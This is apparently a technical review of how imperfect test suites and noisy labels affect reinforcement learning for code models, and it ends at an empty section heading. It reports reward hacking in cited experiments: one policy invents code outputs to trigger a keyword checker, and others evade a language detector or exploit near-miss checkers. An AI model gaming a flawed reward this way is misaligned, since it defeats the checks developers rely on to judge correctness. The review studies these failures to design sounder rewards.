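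They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model and 10,239 Python problems. They treated the verdicts of the problems' own tests as correct and flipped some at random. They trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of 594 problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
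| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The policy improved even when the reward went to 70 percent of its wrong programs. At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous. This order follows from their formula. At an accuracy of 13 percent, J/σ is about 1.6 if all the errors are false negatives and about 0.7 if they are all false positives. Above 50 percent accuracy the order reverses, so for random errors the warning may not apply to a policy that already solves most of its training problems.

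The experiment only partly supports "Rate, not fate". The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so they show that noise slows learning but not that noisy runs eventually catch up. In the theory, noisy runs are guaranteed to catch up only without a KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back toward its starting point, and a lower J makes it settle at a lower accuracy. Slower learning also reduces final accuracy for a developer who can train for only a fixed number of steps.

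A more serious difficulty is that the formula applies to each problem separately. Random flips give every problem the same J, but in real test suites J varies from problem to problem. In the earlier example, a test expects 0 for an empty list when the problem calls for an error. No correct program passes it, so q is 1 and J is −p. Training then pushes the policy the wrong way on that problem, even if J averages 0.65 over the whole dataset.

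### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Plesner and colleagues asked whether the way errors fall within a group matters, as well as how many there are. They trained on 374 MBPP problems, with three tests each, and rewarded the share of tests passed. The verdicts for a group form a grid with a row for each program and a column for each test. They flipped verdicts in four patterns, always with the same chance of turning a pass into a fail as a fail into a pass. These are the best scores on 90 validation problems at a flip rate of 10 percent, as the average percentage of unflipped tests passed:

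| What one flip changes | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| The whole grid | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test, for every program in the group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| One program, on every test | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One program on one test | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Flipping the whole grid reverses the sign of every advantage. With a flip rate of f, the average advantage is therefore 1 − 2f times the clean one. This factor is J again, because p and q both equal f. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the policy still gets 60 percent of the signal. Flipping results for single programs changes which programs look better than their neighbors. These flips lowered scores by 3 to 5 points, although most of these settings had only one or two runs.

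Plesner and colleagues tested whole-grid flips most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B per setting. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 reached without flips at every rate tested up to 20 percent. It was 1.4 points lower at 25 percent, 2.0 lower at 30 percent, and substantially lower at 40 percent and above. The uncertainty is larger than the differences up to 30 percent. At 20 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they say the results do not establish how much noise is tolerable in general.

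A wrong expected output in a generated test most resembles the pattern in which one test is wrong for every program in the group, which lowered these models' scores by about 1 point. But Plesner and colleagues drew new flips every time the policy returned to a problem, so a test that was wrong on one visit was probably right on the next, and over several visits the correct verdicts outnumbered the wrong ones. A bad test in a fixed suite is wrong on every visit. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their flips do not model persistent blind spots.

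Their paper also contains a less reassuring result. In two further runs, the reward came from a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 87.1, not far below clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 and then declined to 65.2, while the judge's own scores kept rising. The untrained model had scored 48.7, so training with even the weak judge helped, though perhaps mainly by teaching the model to finish its answers and put them in the required format. Each judge had a single run, and the rising scores came from training problems while the declining ones came from validation problems. Still, a judge's mistakes depend on what it reads, so a policy can learn to produce programs that cause them, which it can't do with random flips.

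### Errors that repeat

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, center their reply on the distinction between random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is correct, and systematic errors, which depend on what the answer looks like. They added each kind to an otherwise perfect checker for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With no errors added, their two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, improved from about 20 percent correct to about 90 percent.

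Moderate random errors delayed learning and barely changed the final score, as the theory predicts. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so nearly every correct answer failed at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

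Systematic false positives were worse. One checker accepted any answer within a fixed relative error of the true one. By about step 50, almost every answer passed, right or wrong, and learning stalled. This fits the formula for J, which is near 0 when the false-positive rate is near 1. Egashira and colleagues also tried halving the accepted range to cover only answers above the true value or only answers below it. The initial false-positive rate fell, but the results got worse.

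Another checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then do mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy reached a plateau. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code it could not run and invent the output. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of 58 studies, reports final accuracy of 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent for clean training.

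The "python" result contradicts the rule that a positive J means learning. This checker never rejected a correct answer, so J could not go below zero, but accuracy still collapsed. The rule fails because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, whereas here a recognizable group of them always passed, and the policy could produce more of that group. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how often the untrained model produced the rewarded pattern, and on whether answers with that pattern tended to be better or worse than the rest. Rewarding a common pattern caused collapse if the pattern correlated with wrong answers, and usually led to a plateau if it correlated with right ones.

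The keyword checkers are a weak analogy for test suites, because a suite runs the program, which can't pass just by containing a certain word. The checker that accepted near misses is a closer analogy, because a suite with thin coverage also gives full reward to a program that is nearly right. This suggests that a plateau is the likelier danger. But Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand, for arithmetic, so their results show the effects repeated errors can have, but not which effects to expect from the errors in a real suite.

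### A real suite with real holes

Zhang ran that test in the experiment whose main figures appeared earlier. The errors were already in a suite that developers train on, and they repeat on every attempt. Before collecting the results, Zhang wrote down the main comparison, the number of runs and the threshold for a meaningful loss.

A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model was trained with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 MBPP problems, with a group size of eight and no KL penalty. Five runs used the original tests for reward, and five more, with the same problems and random seeds, used the extra MBPP+ tests. Every policy was also scored with MBPP+ tests on the 292 new problems.

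The runs on the original tests ended 0.20 points behind on the new problems, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, below the 1.5-point threshold Zhang had set for a meaningful loss. The gaps in the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but, by that standard, did not meaningfully harm the policy.

This standard is loose, though. Training improved the policies by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on the others, or about 2 points overall. The original tests could have removed most of that gain and still stayed within the threshold of 1.5. The bound of 0.75 still allows for a loss of more than a third of the gain, although the best estimate, 0.20, is about a tenth. On 47 new problems whose original tests were leaky, the runs on the original tests ended 1.60 points behind, but Zhang did not originally plan this comparison, five problems account for 60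 percent of the difference, and a second model showed the opposite pattern.

An audit that took little compute predicted which problems would have the highest rates of false positives among rewarded programs. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the model and recorded what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across 216 problems, the ranking by this share closely matched the ranking by false-positive rate during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Adjusting for problem difficulty barely changed the correlation. Two other small models gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

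Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Only 47.57 percent were wrong, and the interval is wide (36 to 61 percent) because the cases cluster in a few problems. In the rest, an extra test had rejected correct code, used an input that the problem did not allow, required an unstated convention or timed out. The estimate started at 69 percent and fell as Zhang found more failures that the programs had not caused. So the number of wrong programs that passed the original tests was perhaps half the raw count, which may partly explain why they did so little harm.

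The policy did not learn to exploit the leak either. False positives made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. On 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent leaks, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false positives as of the trained models'. Zhang concludes that the original tests let through mistakes the models were already making, and that training with those tests did not add new ones. In twelve further 800-step runs with the two other models, the share of groups in which every passing program was wrong did not grow, while performance on new problems kept improving. The data could have revealed a fairly small rise in that share for one of those models, but for the other, a rise of four points over the run would have gone unnoticed about 63 percent of the time.

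People wrote the leaky tests in this experiment, and a program generated the tests used as the check. The experiment is therefore good evidence about thin coverage but weak evidence about wrong expected outputs, which are a more distinctive fault of model-written tests. It does include one direct result on generated tests, which is that the five runs rewarded by the MBPP+ tests improved at least as much as the five rewarded by human-written tests, even though some of the extra tests were faulty.

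The finding also affects how to read Plesner and colleagues' results. They took their "clean" reward from the same three MBPP tests per problem, and in Zhang's audit about 15 percent of the programs that passed those tests failed the extra ones. Both their training and their validation scores therefore include repeated errors of this kind, on top of the flips they added. Their comparison can show the effect of the flips but not of the errors already there.

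### What a policy can exploit

*Checking the Checkers* attributes the disagreement among these experiments to the type of error, which mattered more than the error rate across its 58 studies. Random errors mostly slowed learning. False positives that the policy could learn to trigger led to a plateau or a collapse, sometimes even when they were rare at first. Repeated errors tied to particular problems, which the policy could not trigger, lowered accuracy gradually or did bounded damage. The review calls a repeated false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. It also reports that in the arithmetic experiments, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

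The holes in the MBPP tests were hard to exploit because each seems to have been confined to a single problem. That may not hold when one model writes the tests for every problem. With most suites, the reward also doesn't favor wrong programs over correct ones in the same group when both pass. The wrong programs that pass tend to be nearly right, so rewarding them reinforces much that is useful.

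Wrong expected outputs in generated tests probably fall into the group of errors that the policy cannot trigger at will. The closest evidence in the review is about mathematics. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. The average score on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A test generator that misreads a question in the same way as the policy would produce similar errors. These losses are well short of a collapse, but more training on the same answers would not remove them.

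The review also shows that tolerance for random errors varies widely between models. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, a Qwen model still reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 percent without the errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30 percent, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

If exploitability decides the outcome, an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to whether a suite is good enough. The harmless and harmful cases differ in how the false-positive rate changes during training. The share of false positives barely changed over 400 steps of Zhang's experiment, while in the arithmetic experiment with near misses the false-positive rate rose almost to 1 within 50 steps. Tracking this change requires a judgment of correctness from outside the reward tests, and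 Zhang could call the leak harmless only because the extra tests provided one. The experiments on this side of the debate are a good reason not to panic over a gap, but a developer with a new test generator still needs the outside check because they do not know in advance which case applies.

### Generated tests with corrected answers

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer the most direct support for training on generated tests, since it reports results equal to or better than those from training on "human-annotated" tests. Its method trains two models against each other. One writes programs and is rewarded for the share of tests they pass. The other reads each program and writes five tests for it, and its reward rises when the tests are valid and when the program fails them. The Mistake Book, a store of tests that earlier programs failed, keeps old bugs from coming back.

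They trained versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 111 steps on 9,688 problems. The scores are percentages averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model | No training | "Golden" tests | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2 | 56.2 | 57.0 |
| 3B | 60.8 | 65.1 | 66.2 |
| 7B | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Code-A1 scores higher every time, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Wang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs, so it is safer to read the results as about equal. They also used a fixed set of tests from the trained test writer in ordinary training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then reached 56.8, compared with 55.4 when the tests came from an untrained writer.

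The method depends on having a reference solution for every problem, which many developers of generated tests don't have. Wang and colleagues run each test's input through that solution before using the test, and if the test writer predicted the wrong output, they replace it with the solution's output. A wrong expected output can survive only if the reference solution is wrong. In one variant, the test writer supplied only inputs and the reference solution supplied every output, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy still scored 56.6, so the writer's own predictions contributed almost nothing to training the policy. The result supports using model-written inputs with trusted outputs. The fixed-test baseline in ZeroCoder, where no reference solution corrected the expected outputs, is closer to the situation that worries people, and its performance fell.

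The comparison with human-written tests is also doubtful. The questions and golden tests come from KodCode-V1, which its creators call a synthetic dataset. According to *CodeScaler* (2026), a paper on reward models for code, GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests, and they were verified by running the solutions against the tests. The golden tests and reference solutions therefore both appear to be model-written. If so, the experiment compares tests that adapt to the policy with a fixed set of generated tests, and it has no human-written baseline.

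One of the paper's examples shows that the golden tests can miss bugs. The task is to find all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The policy's first program returned some sets twice and still passed all eight golden tests. After training, the test writer produced inputs such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which expose the bug.

On this reading, the paper's headline comparison no longer holds, but its results offer other evidence that imperfect tests do little harm. The golden-test baseline was trained on fixed tests, apparently written by a model, and its scores on outside benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 points, whereas the ZeroCoder baselines' scores fell. Two differences in the tests may explain this. A strong model wrote the KodCode tests, while each ZeroCoder model, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, wrote its own. The KodCode tests also had to at least agree with a solution.

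### Small models and short runs

All of these experiments used small policies. Zhang's had at most 1.5 billion parameters, Rad and colleagues' had 3 billion, Wang and colleagues' up to 7 billion, and Plesner and colleagues' up to 9 billion. The literature as a whole is not much broader. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the policies exceed 32 billion parameters. The review found no studies that train models as agents on long tasks, which is now the most ambitious use of code models. Zhang's claims cover only small models, short problems and runs of this length.

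A larger model could make imperfect tests either less harmful or more harmful. A more capable policy solves more problems correctly, which leaves fewer wrong programs for the tests to accept. But it can also produce triggers that a weaker one never finds, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. In one study in the review, a model that judged answers without a reference caught 68 percent of the wrong answers from weak generators and only 17 percent of those from strong ones. A test suite runs the program instead of reading it, so its detection rate may fall less as generators get stronger, but nobody has measured this during training on generated tests.

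A weaker objection is that the runs were short. In the studies that the review collects, policies that exploited a flaw often did so early. Some collapsed onto empty answers within about 170 steps, and a logic checker's scores began to diverge from the true scores around step 250. Zhang's runs lasted longer than that and showed no growth. But the 800-step runs reused the same 250 short exercises, so they are weak evidence about a policy trained on tens of thousands of problems whose tests all came from one generator. Exploiting a shared blind spot would be rewarded most often in that setting, which none of these experiments covers.

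## The case for spending human-written tests on training

A held-out suite can show a developer that generated tests are rewarding wrong programs, but it doesn't prevent those rewards. If the same human-written tests supplied the reward, the wrong programs they catch would receive none. Holding scarce tests back therefore sacrifices some training benefit, and the loss may be large, since the ZeroCoder models improved with official tests and solutions as the reward and got worse with generated tests.

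Few developers have human-written tests for every training problem, so they would have to combine them with generated ones. They can mix the two kinds within each problem or use different kinds for different problems, and this choice matters more than the ratio of human-written to generated tests.

### Mixing within a problem

If a problem has both kinds of tests, the reward can be a weighted average:

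reward = λ × human + (1 − λ) × generated

Here "human" is 1 if the program passes all the human-written tests and 0 otherwise, "generated" is the same for the generated tests, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs. Two are correct and pass everything, four are wrong but pass the generated tests, and two fail both suites. Their rewards are 1, 1 − λ and 0, so the group's mean is 0.75 − 0.5λ. The four wrong programs beat the mean by 0.25 − 0.5λ, which stays positive until λ reaches 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the GRPO advantages:

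| λ | 2 correct programs | 4 wrong programs that pass the generated tests | 2 programs that fail everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0.25 | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |
| 0.5 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 0.75 | +1.67 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Even a small λ helps, because it immediately puts the correct programs ahead of the wrong ones. But at λ = 0.25, training still makes the four wrong programs more likely.

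The threshold of 0.5 applies only to this group. In general, wrong programs that pass the generated tests have a positive advantage when λ is below f/(c + f), where c is the number of correct programs and f is the number that fail everything. The threshold does not depend on how many wrong programs pass the generated tests. It is high early in training, when most programs fail outright. With one correct program and five failures it is 0.83, so a λ that works late in a run may be too low at the start.

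If the group has no correct program, the threshold is 1, and a weighted average doesn't help. Only wrong programs get any reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 1 − λ. If one wrong program passes the generated tests and the other seven fail, it gets an advantage of +2.65 whether λ is 0 or 0.9. Groups like this were not rare in Zhang's experiment.

λ also needs to be high when generated tests have wrong expected outputs. If a generated test rejects every correct program, a correct program earns λ and a wrong one that passes the test earns 1 − λ, so the correct program earns more only when λ is above 0.5.

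A low λ doesn't reduce the number of human-written tests needed either. The developer needs the whole human suite for a problem at any λ above zero, and most of the expense is in writing it. So if the human suite is good, λ might as well be 1. The main reason to keep the generated tests is that the human suite may cover too little. In that case, it seems better to require a program to pass both suites than to average their scores, because then a program that fails the human suite gets no reward. The drawback is that the generated suite's false negatives remain.

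### Mixing across problems

How many human-written tests training uses up depends on the share of problems that have them. Suppose a developer rewards 10 percent of the problems with human-written tests only and the other 90 percent with generated tests only. If the policy writes the same mix of eight programs for every problem, the four wrong ones get −0.58 on the first group of problems and the full +0.58 on the second.

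Whether the human-written tests help on the other 90 percent of problems depends on whether the policy repeats its mistakes across problems. If it often fails to handle empty lists, a penalty on some problems counteracts the reward on others. In this example, the average advantage reaches zero when half the problems have human-written tests, and at 10 percent it is still +0.46. But if each mistake is specific to one problem, as most mistakes that passed the MBPP tests seem to have been, human-written tests on other problems do not penalize it at any ratio, though they can still make the policy a better programmer in general.

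### What the code experiments compare

A brief search found no published experiment that varies the ratio of human-written to generated tests in reinforcement learning for code. Existing studies compare the two ends of the range. ZeroCoder compares official tests with generated ones, and Code-A1 compares its evolving tests with "golden" tests, which may not be human-written.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, put all of their trusted tests into training. Their method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. They used 4,500 competition problems with "ground-truth" tests, though they do not say whether people wrote those tests. At each step, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. The generated tests do not affect this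 reward, so in the terms used above, λ is 1 on every problem.

The ground-truth tests also determine the separate reward for generated tests. A program counts as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests. A generated test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. CURE's claim to work without "ground-truth code" therefore means only that it needs no reference solutions.

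After 350 steps, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had gained an average of 5.3 points in single-attempt accuracy across five benchmarks. The share of their generated tests that were correct rose by 37.8 points.

CURE also suggests a way to get more use from a small supply of trusted tests. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with CURE, then used the tests it wrote to reward a fresh 14-billion-parameter policy. After 150 steps, the policy had improved about as much as it did with rewards from ground-truth tests. About 28 percent of the smaller model's tests were wrong on the competition problems set aside for evaluation, so the result is also evidence that a policy can tolerate many wrong tests. It doesn't show that trusted tests are unnecessary, because the smaller model had learned from them.

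Their theory gives a condition for this kind of tolerance. Let u be the chance that a generated test is correct, s the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and t the chance that it passes a wrong test. They assume that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. If

μ = u(1 − s) − (1 − u)t

is positive, then with enough tests, a correct program will almost certainly pass more of them than a wrong program does. A correct program passes a random test with probability u and a wrong one with probability us + (1 − u)t. The difference is μ, so μ is Youden's index, J, for a single test. But the result requires the tests to err independently. If the test writer always forgets empty lists, writing more tests won't help.

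### Labels in mathematics

Researchers who train models on mathematics have varied the amount of trusted reward more directly. Their equivalent of a human-written suite is a label, the known answer to a problem. When a problem has no label, they often reward the policy's most common answer, called a pseudo-label.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on different mixtures of labeled and unlabeled problems. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

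| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabeled, best of four methods | 38.3 |
| 1,000 labeled | 39.4 |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, simply combined | 39.2 to 40.0 |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, with TRAPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 labeled | 43.1 |
| 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled, with TRAPO | 45.6 |
| 45,000 labeled | 45.5 |

Yang and colleagues tried the across-problem mixing described above, combining labeled and unlabeled problems in training, with labels for a quarter of the problems. They tested four substitutes for the missing labels, and adding 3,000 unlabeled problems changed the score by between −0.2 and +0.6 points. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, three of the four versions did worse than training on the labeled problems alone.

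TRAPO uses the labeled problems to select which unlabeled ones to train on. For each problem, it tracks the share of answers that match the label or pseudo-label over training. Of the unlabeled problems, it then uses only those whose curves resemble the average curve for the labeled ones. With this filter, the same 3,000 unlabeled problems added 3.2 points. A developer could try something similar with code by comparing pass rates on generated tests with those on human-written tests, but Yang and colleagues did not test this on code.

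With 4,000 labels, TRAPO matched training on 45,000, partly because most of the 45,000 added little. Training on the first 4,000 alone scored within 2.4 points of the full set. Yang and colleagues note that many passes over a small set can beat fewer passes over a large one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reports matching or beating full supervision with 10 percent of the labels, but not for code.

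### Choosing which problems to label

If a developer can pay for only some labels, it makes sense to buy them where the existing reward is most misleading. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this on about 17,400 mathematics problems. They labeled 20 percent and used majority answers as pseudo-labels for the rest.

The corrective advantage gap measures how misleading a pseudo-label is. It is the distance between two lists of advantages for the same group of answers, one calculated with the true answer and the other with the pseudo-label. In the eight-program example, the gap between human-written and generated tests is 3.3. A gap of 0 would mean the two lists are identical, and the maximum, about 5.7, would mean they push the policy in opposite directions.

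Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so a developer cannot use it to choose which problems to label. Wang and colleagues therefore built CARE, which trains small classifiers to predict the distance from signals such as how much the policy's answers disagree. CARE selects the problems with the largest predicted distance for labeling, keeps the pseudo-labels classified as reliable, and drops the remaining problems.

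| How the 20 percent were chosen | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels at all | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| At random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Most disagreement among answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Least probable answers | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Largest true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Labels for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

*Checking the Checkers* summarizes this experiment by saying that labels for 20 percent of problems prevented collapse when targeted but not when random. However, only some kinds of targeting worked. When problems were chosen by disagreement or by low probability, the runs collapsed just as the random ones did. Choosing by the true distance largely avoided collapse, but no developer could do that in practice, and it did not improve the smallest model's score. CARE both avoided collapse and raised the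 scores, but it also discarded many bad pseudo-labels, so its results cannot be attributed to better targeting alone.

Every selection method did better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the labeled 20 percent than when they also used pseudo-labels for the other 80 percent. A developer with good tests for a fifth of the problems should therefore at least try training on that fifth alone.

Code may be more forgiving because a fixed suite of generated tests doesn't change with the policy, as a majority answer does. As the policy grew more confident in its mistakes, the pseudo-labels became less accurate and reinforced those mistakes. Tests that the policy writes for itself during training can deteriorate in the same way.

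For code, Zhang's audit of the MBPP tests offers some evidence that targeting can work. According to *Checking the Checkers*, repairing the 18 worst test suites among 250 problems removed about half of the false positives among rewarded programs. But finding those suites required a more thorough set of tests for every problem, and the false positives in that experiment had barely affected performance on new problems.

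### How often the trusted reward must appear

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues used a flawed checker for most training steps and occasionally used an exact one. Each step drew new problems, so using the exact checker every tenth step gave 10 percent of the problems a trusted reward.

Adding an exact check every 10 steps was enough to turn a plateau caused by the flawed checker alone into a delay. When the flawed checker had caused a collapse, checking that often only slowed the collapse slightly, and an exact check was needed every 2 steps to prevent it.

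In most cases the policy kept producing the pattern that fooled the flawed checker, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Nearly every answer then passed on the flawed steps, so the advantages there were close to zero and the policy learned almost entirely from the exact steps. A developer in this situation would be paying to run generated tests that the policy no longer learns from.

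Another of their experiments weakly suggests that spreading exact checks among the answers to each problem works better. They changed the checker that accepted any answer containing "python" so that it did this only 80 percent of the time, which is equivalent to checking a random fifth of the answers exactly. Training was much slower than with a clean reward, but it no longer collapsed completely. The comparison does not prove that spreading the checks is better, because this experiment checked a larger share exactly, a fifth rather than a tenth. For code, spreading the checks would require human-written tests for every problem, so it better suits developers whose main expense is running tests rather than writing them.

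### What correcting a wrong reward is worth

The mathematics experiment mentioned earlier comes from Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Replacing 10 percent of a dataset's correct answers with the model's own wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Accuracy kept falling as the share of wrong answers rose, and they found no safe level.

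Zhu and Kang used the same dataset that an earlier study had used to argue that models learn well from entirely incorrect labels. But 16.4 percent of the supposedly incorrect answers were right or could not be ruled out as right, so Zhu and Kang first removed these, leaving 12,769 problems.

The curve also gives a rough estimate of how much a model gains when good labels replace bad ones. Suppose that 10 percent of a developer's generated suites reward the wrong thing, and that code follows the same curve as mathematics. Replacing a random fifth of all the suites with good human-written ones would lower the share of bad suites from 10 to 8 percent and gain about 0.3 points. Replacing only the bad suites would take half as many human-written ones and gain 1.5 points. So if the generated suites are mostly sound, replacing a random share of them with human-written tests would improve the model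 only slightly.

In their experiment closest to code, Zhu and Kang trained models to translate questions into database queries. The reward compared the results of the model's query with those of a reference query. They took 600 questions from a popular dataset, checked the reference queries by hand, and corrected 372 of them. They then trained five models, of 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower with the original version. Careful work on only 600 problems made a large difference to models far bigger than those in the other experiments, which is good evidence for spending expert effort on the reward. But 62 percent of the original references were wrong, and few developers would start with a reward that bad.

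### What a developer gives up

Zhu and Kang's experiments also show why a developer should not use every trusted label for reward. In the mathematics experiment, the average training reward was 149 percent higher with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones, because the model easily reproduced its own mistakes. A developer choosing between those two runs by training reward would have picked the worse one. In the database experiment, they measured the damage on a separate benchmark of 498 questions, after confirming another group's corrections to 161 of them. They needed these held-out labels to find out that training on trusted labels had helped.

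Human-written tests that supply reward are no longer independent evidence. If they supply the whole reward on a problem, the training reward and the human-test pass rate are the same number, so the gap between them is zero however many wrong programs pass. If λ is between 0 and 1, the gap can still be positive, but the policy is trained to shrink it and may do so by exploiting cases that the human-written tests miss.

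Tuning also makes the tests less independent, though less directly. Suppose a developer tries 20 values of λ, tests each on 200 problems and keeps the best. With a pass rate near 0.4, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If all 20 values were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would be about 6 points too high on average. Using the same 200 problems for every value correlates the errors, which would reduce the bias but not eliminate it. Yang and colleagues avoided this in TRAPO by using a validation set to choose which saved version of the model to keep and reporting results on other benchmarks.

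Measuring the generated tests' error rates to correct the reward is also tuning. *Checking the Checkers* describes gains of up to 6.7 points from such corrections in mathematics, with error rates taken from a labeled sample. Zhu and Kang found that such a correction did not help when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even when they gave it the true error rate.

### A three-way split

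A developer can serve all of these purposes by dividing the problems that have human-written tests into three groups. Here is one possible division of 4,000 such problems:

| Group | Problems | Use of the human-written tests | What their pass rate shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3,400 | They pay the policy | How well the policy has learned to pass these tests |
| Tuning | 200 | They help choose λ, filter generated tests and pick a saved version | An estimate of correctness that is probably too high |
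| Untouched | 400 | They only measure | An independent estimate, as good as the tests themselves |

The held-out set does not have to grow with the training set, because the standard error for 400 problems is the same whether the policy trains on 5,000 problems or 50,000. A developer with more human-written tests therefore needs to hold out a smaller share of them.

In the TRAPO results, increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 4,000 added 3.7 points. If each doubling adds the same amount, as is usual, keeping 600 of 4,000 problems out of the reward group would lose roughly 0.4 points. With only 1,000 problems, holding back 600 would lose about 2.4 points, so a developer might prefer to hold back only 100. The standard error would then be about 5 points, still small enough to reveal a 28-point gap like the one in the worst of the invented cases. The estimated losses depend on human-written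 tests helping as much in code as labels do in mathematics, which nobody has measured.

The policy should still train on the problems whose human-written tests are held out, with generated tests as the reward. Otherwise the held-out tests would only give an ordinary benchmark score. Training on these problems also reduces the drawback of holding back their tests, because the policy can still learn from the problems, though with a worse reward.

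The developer should draw the untouched group at random before choosing where human-written tests would do the most good as reward. If the developer first moves the problems with the worst generated suites into the reward group, the remaining problems will have better suites than average, and the measured gap will be smaller than the gap across the original collection. Drawing the untouched group first causes a milder error in the other direction, because that group will contain some bad suites of the kind the developer has replaced elsewhere. The developer can correct for this by applying the same selection rule to the untouched problems and reporting the selected ones separately. Near-copies of a problem should all go into the same group, or the policy will have trained on tests very similar to the ones meant to be independent.

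## How well human-written tests measure correctness

Human-written tests are useful for evaluation or training only if they can distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Even the argument that imperfect tests do little harm depends on a better test suite to measure that harm. But human-written tests, like generated ones, miss some bugs and reject some correct programs, and both errors distort the gap between a model's scores on the two kinds of tests.

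### What human authors contribute

People are less likely to share the model's mistakes, because they would have to misread the problem in the same way independently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models repaired real software on 449 tasks. Of the repairs that passed generated tests, 22 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33 percent of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's withheld tests from the projects' developers. After the models revised their work using the generated tests, those shares rose to 26 and 36 percent.

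A person can also work out what a specification intends and which mistakes are likely. People who write programming-competition problems do this well, but coding agents now come close. Xie, Xie and colleagues (*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, 2026) gave five agents the statement and one correct solution for each of 106 problems from the competition site AtCoder, and had them write up to 50 test inputs per problem. The researchers then ran these inputs on buggy programs that AtCoder had rejected. AtCoder's own suites caught 93.6 percent of the programs when rerun, the agents' suites caught 91.9 to 93.2 percent, and random inputs caught about 83 percent. The comparison favors AtCoder because its verdicts determined which programs were in the sample.

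Developers should also check that people wrote the tests. According to *VeriContest* (2026), neither LeetCode nor Codeforces, another competition site, releases its hidden tests. Xie and colleagues note that two popular collections of competition problems, CodeContests and TACO, replace the missing tests with ones that a program or a language model generated. A developer who holds out one of those suites may be comparing generated tests with other generated tests.

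### Bugs that human-written tests miss

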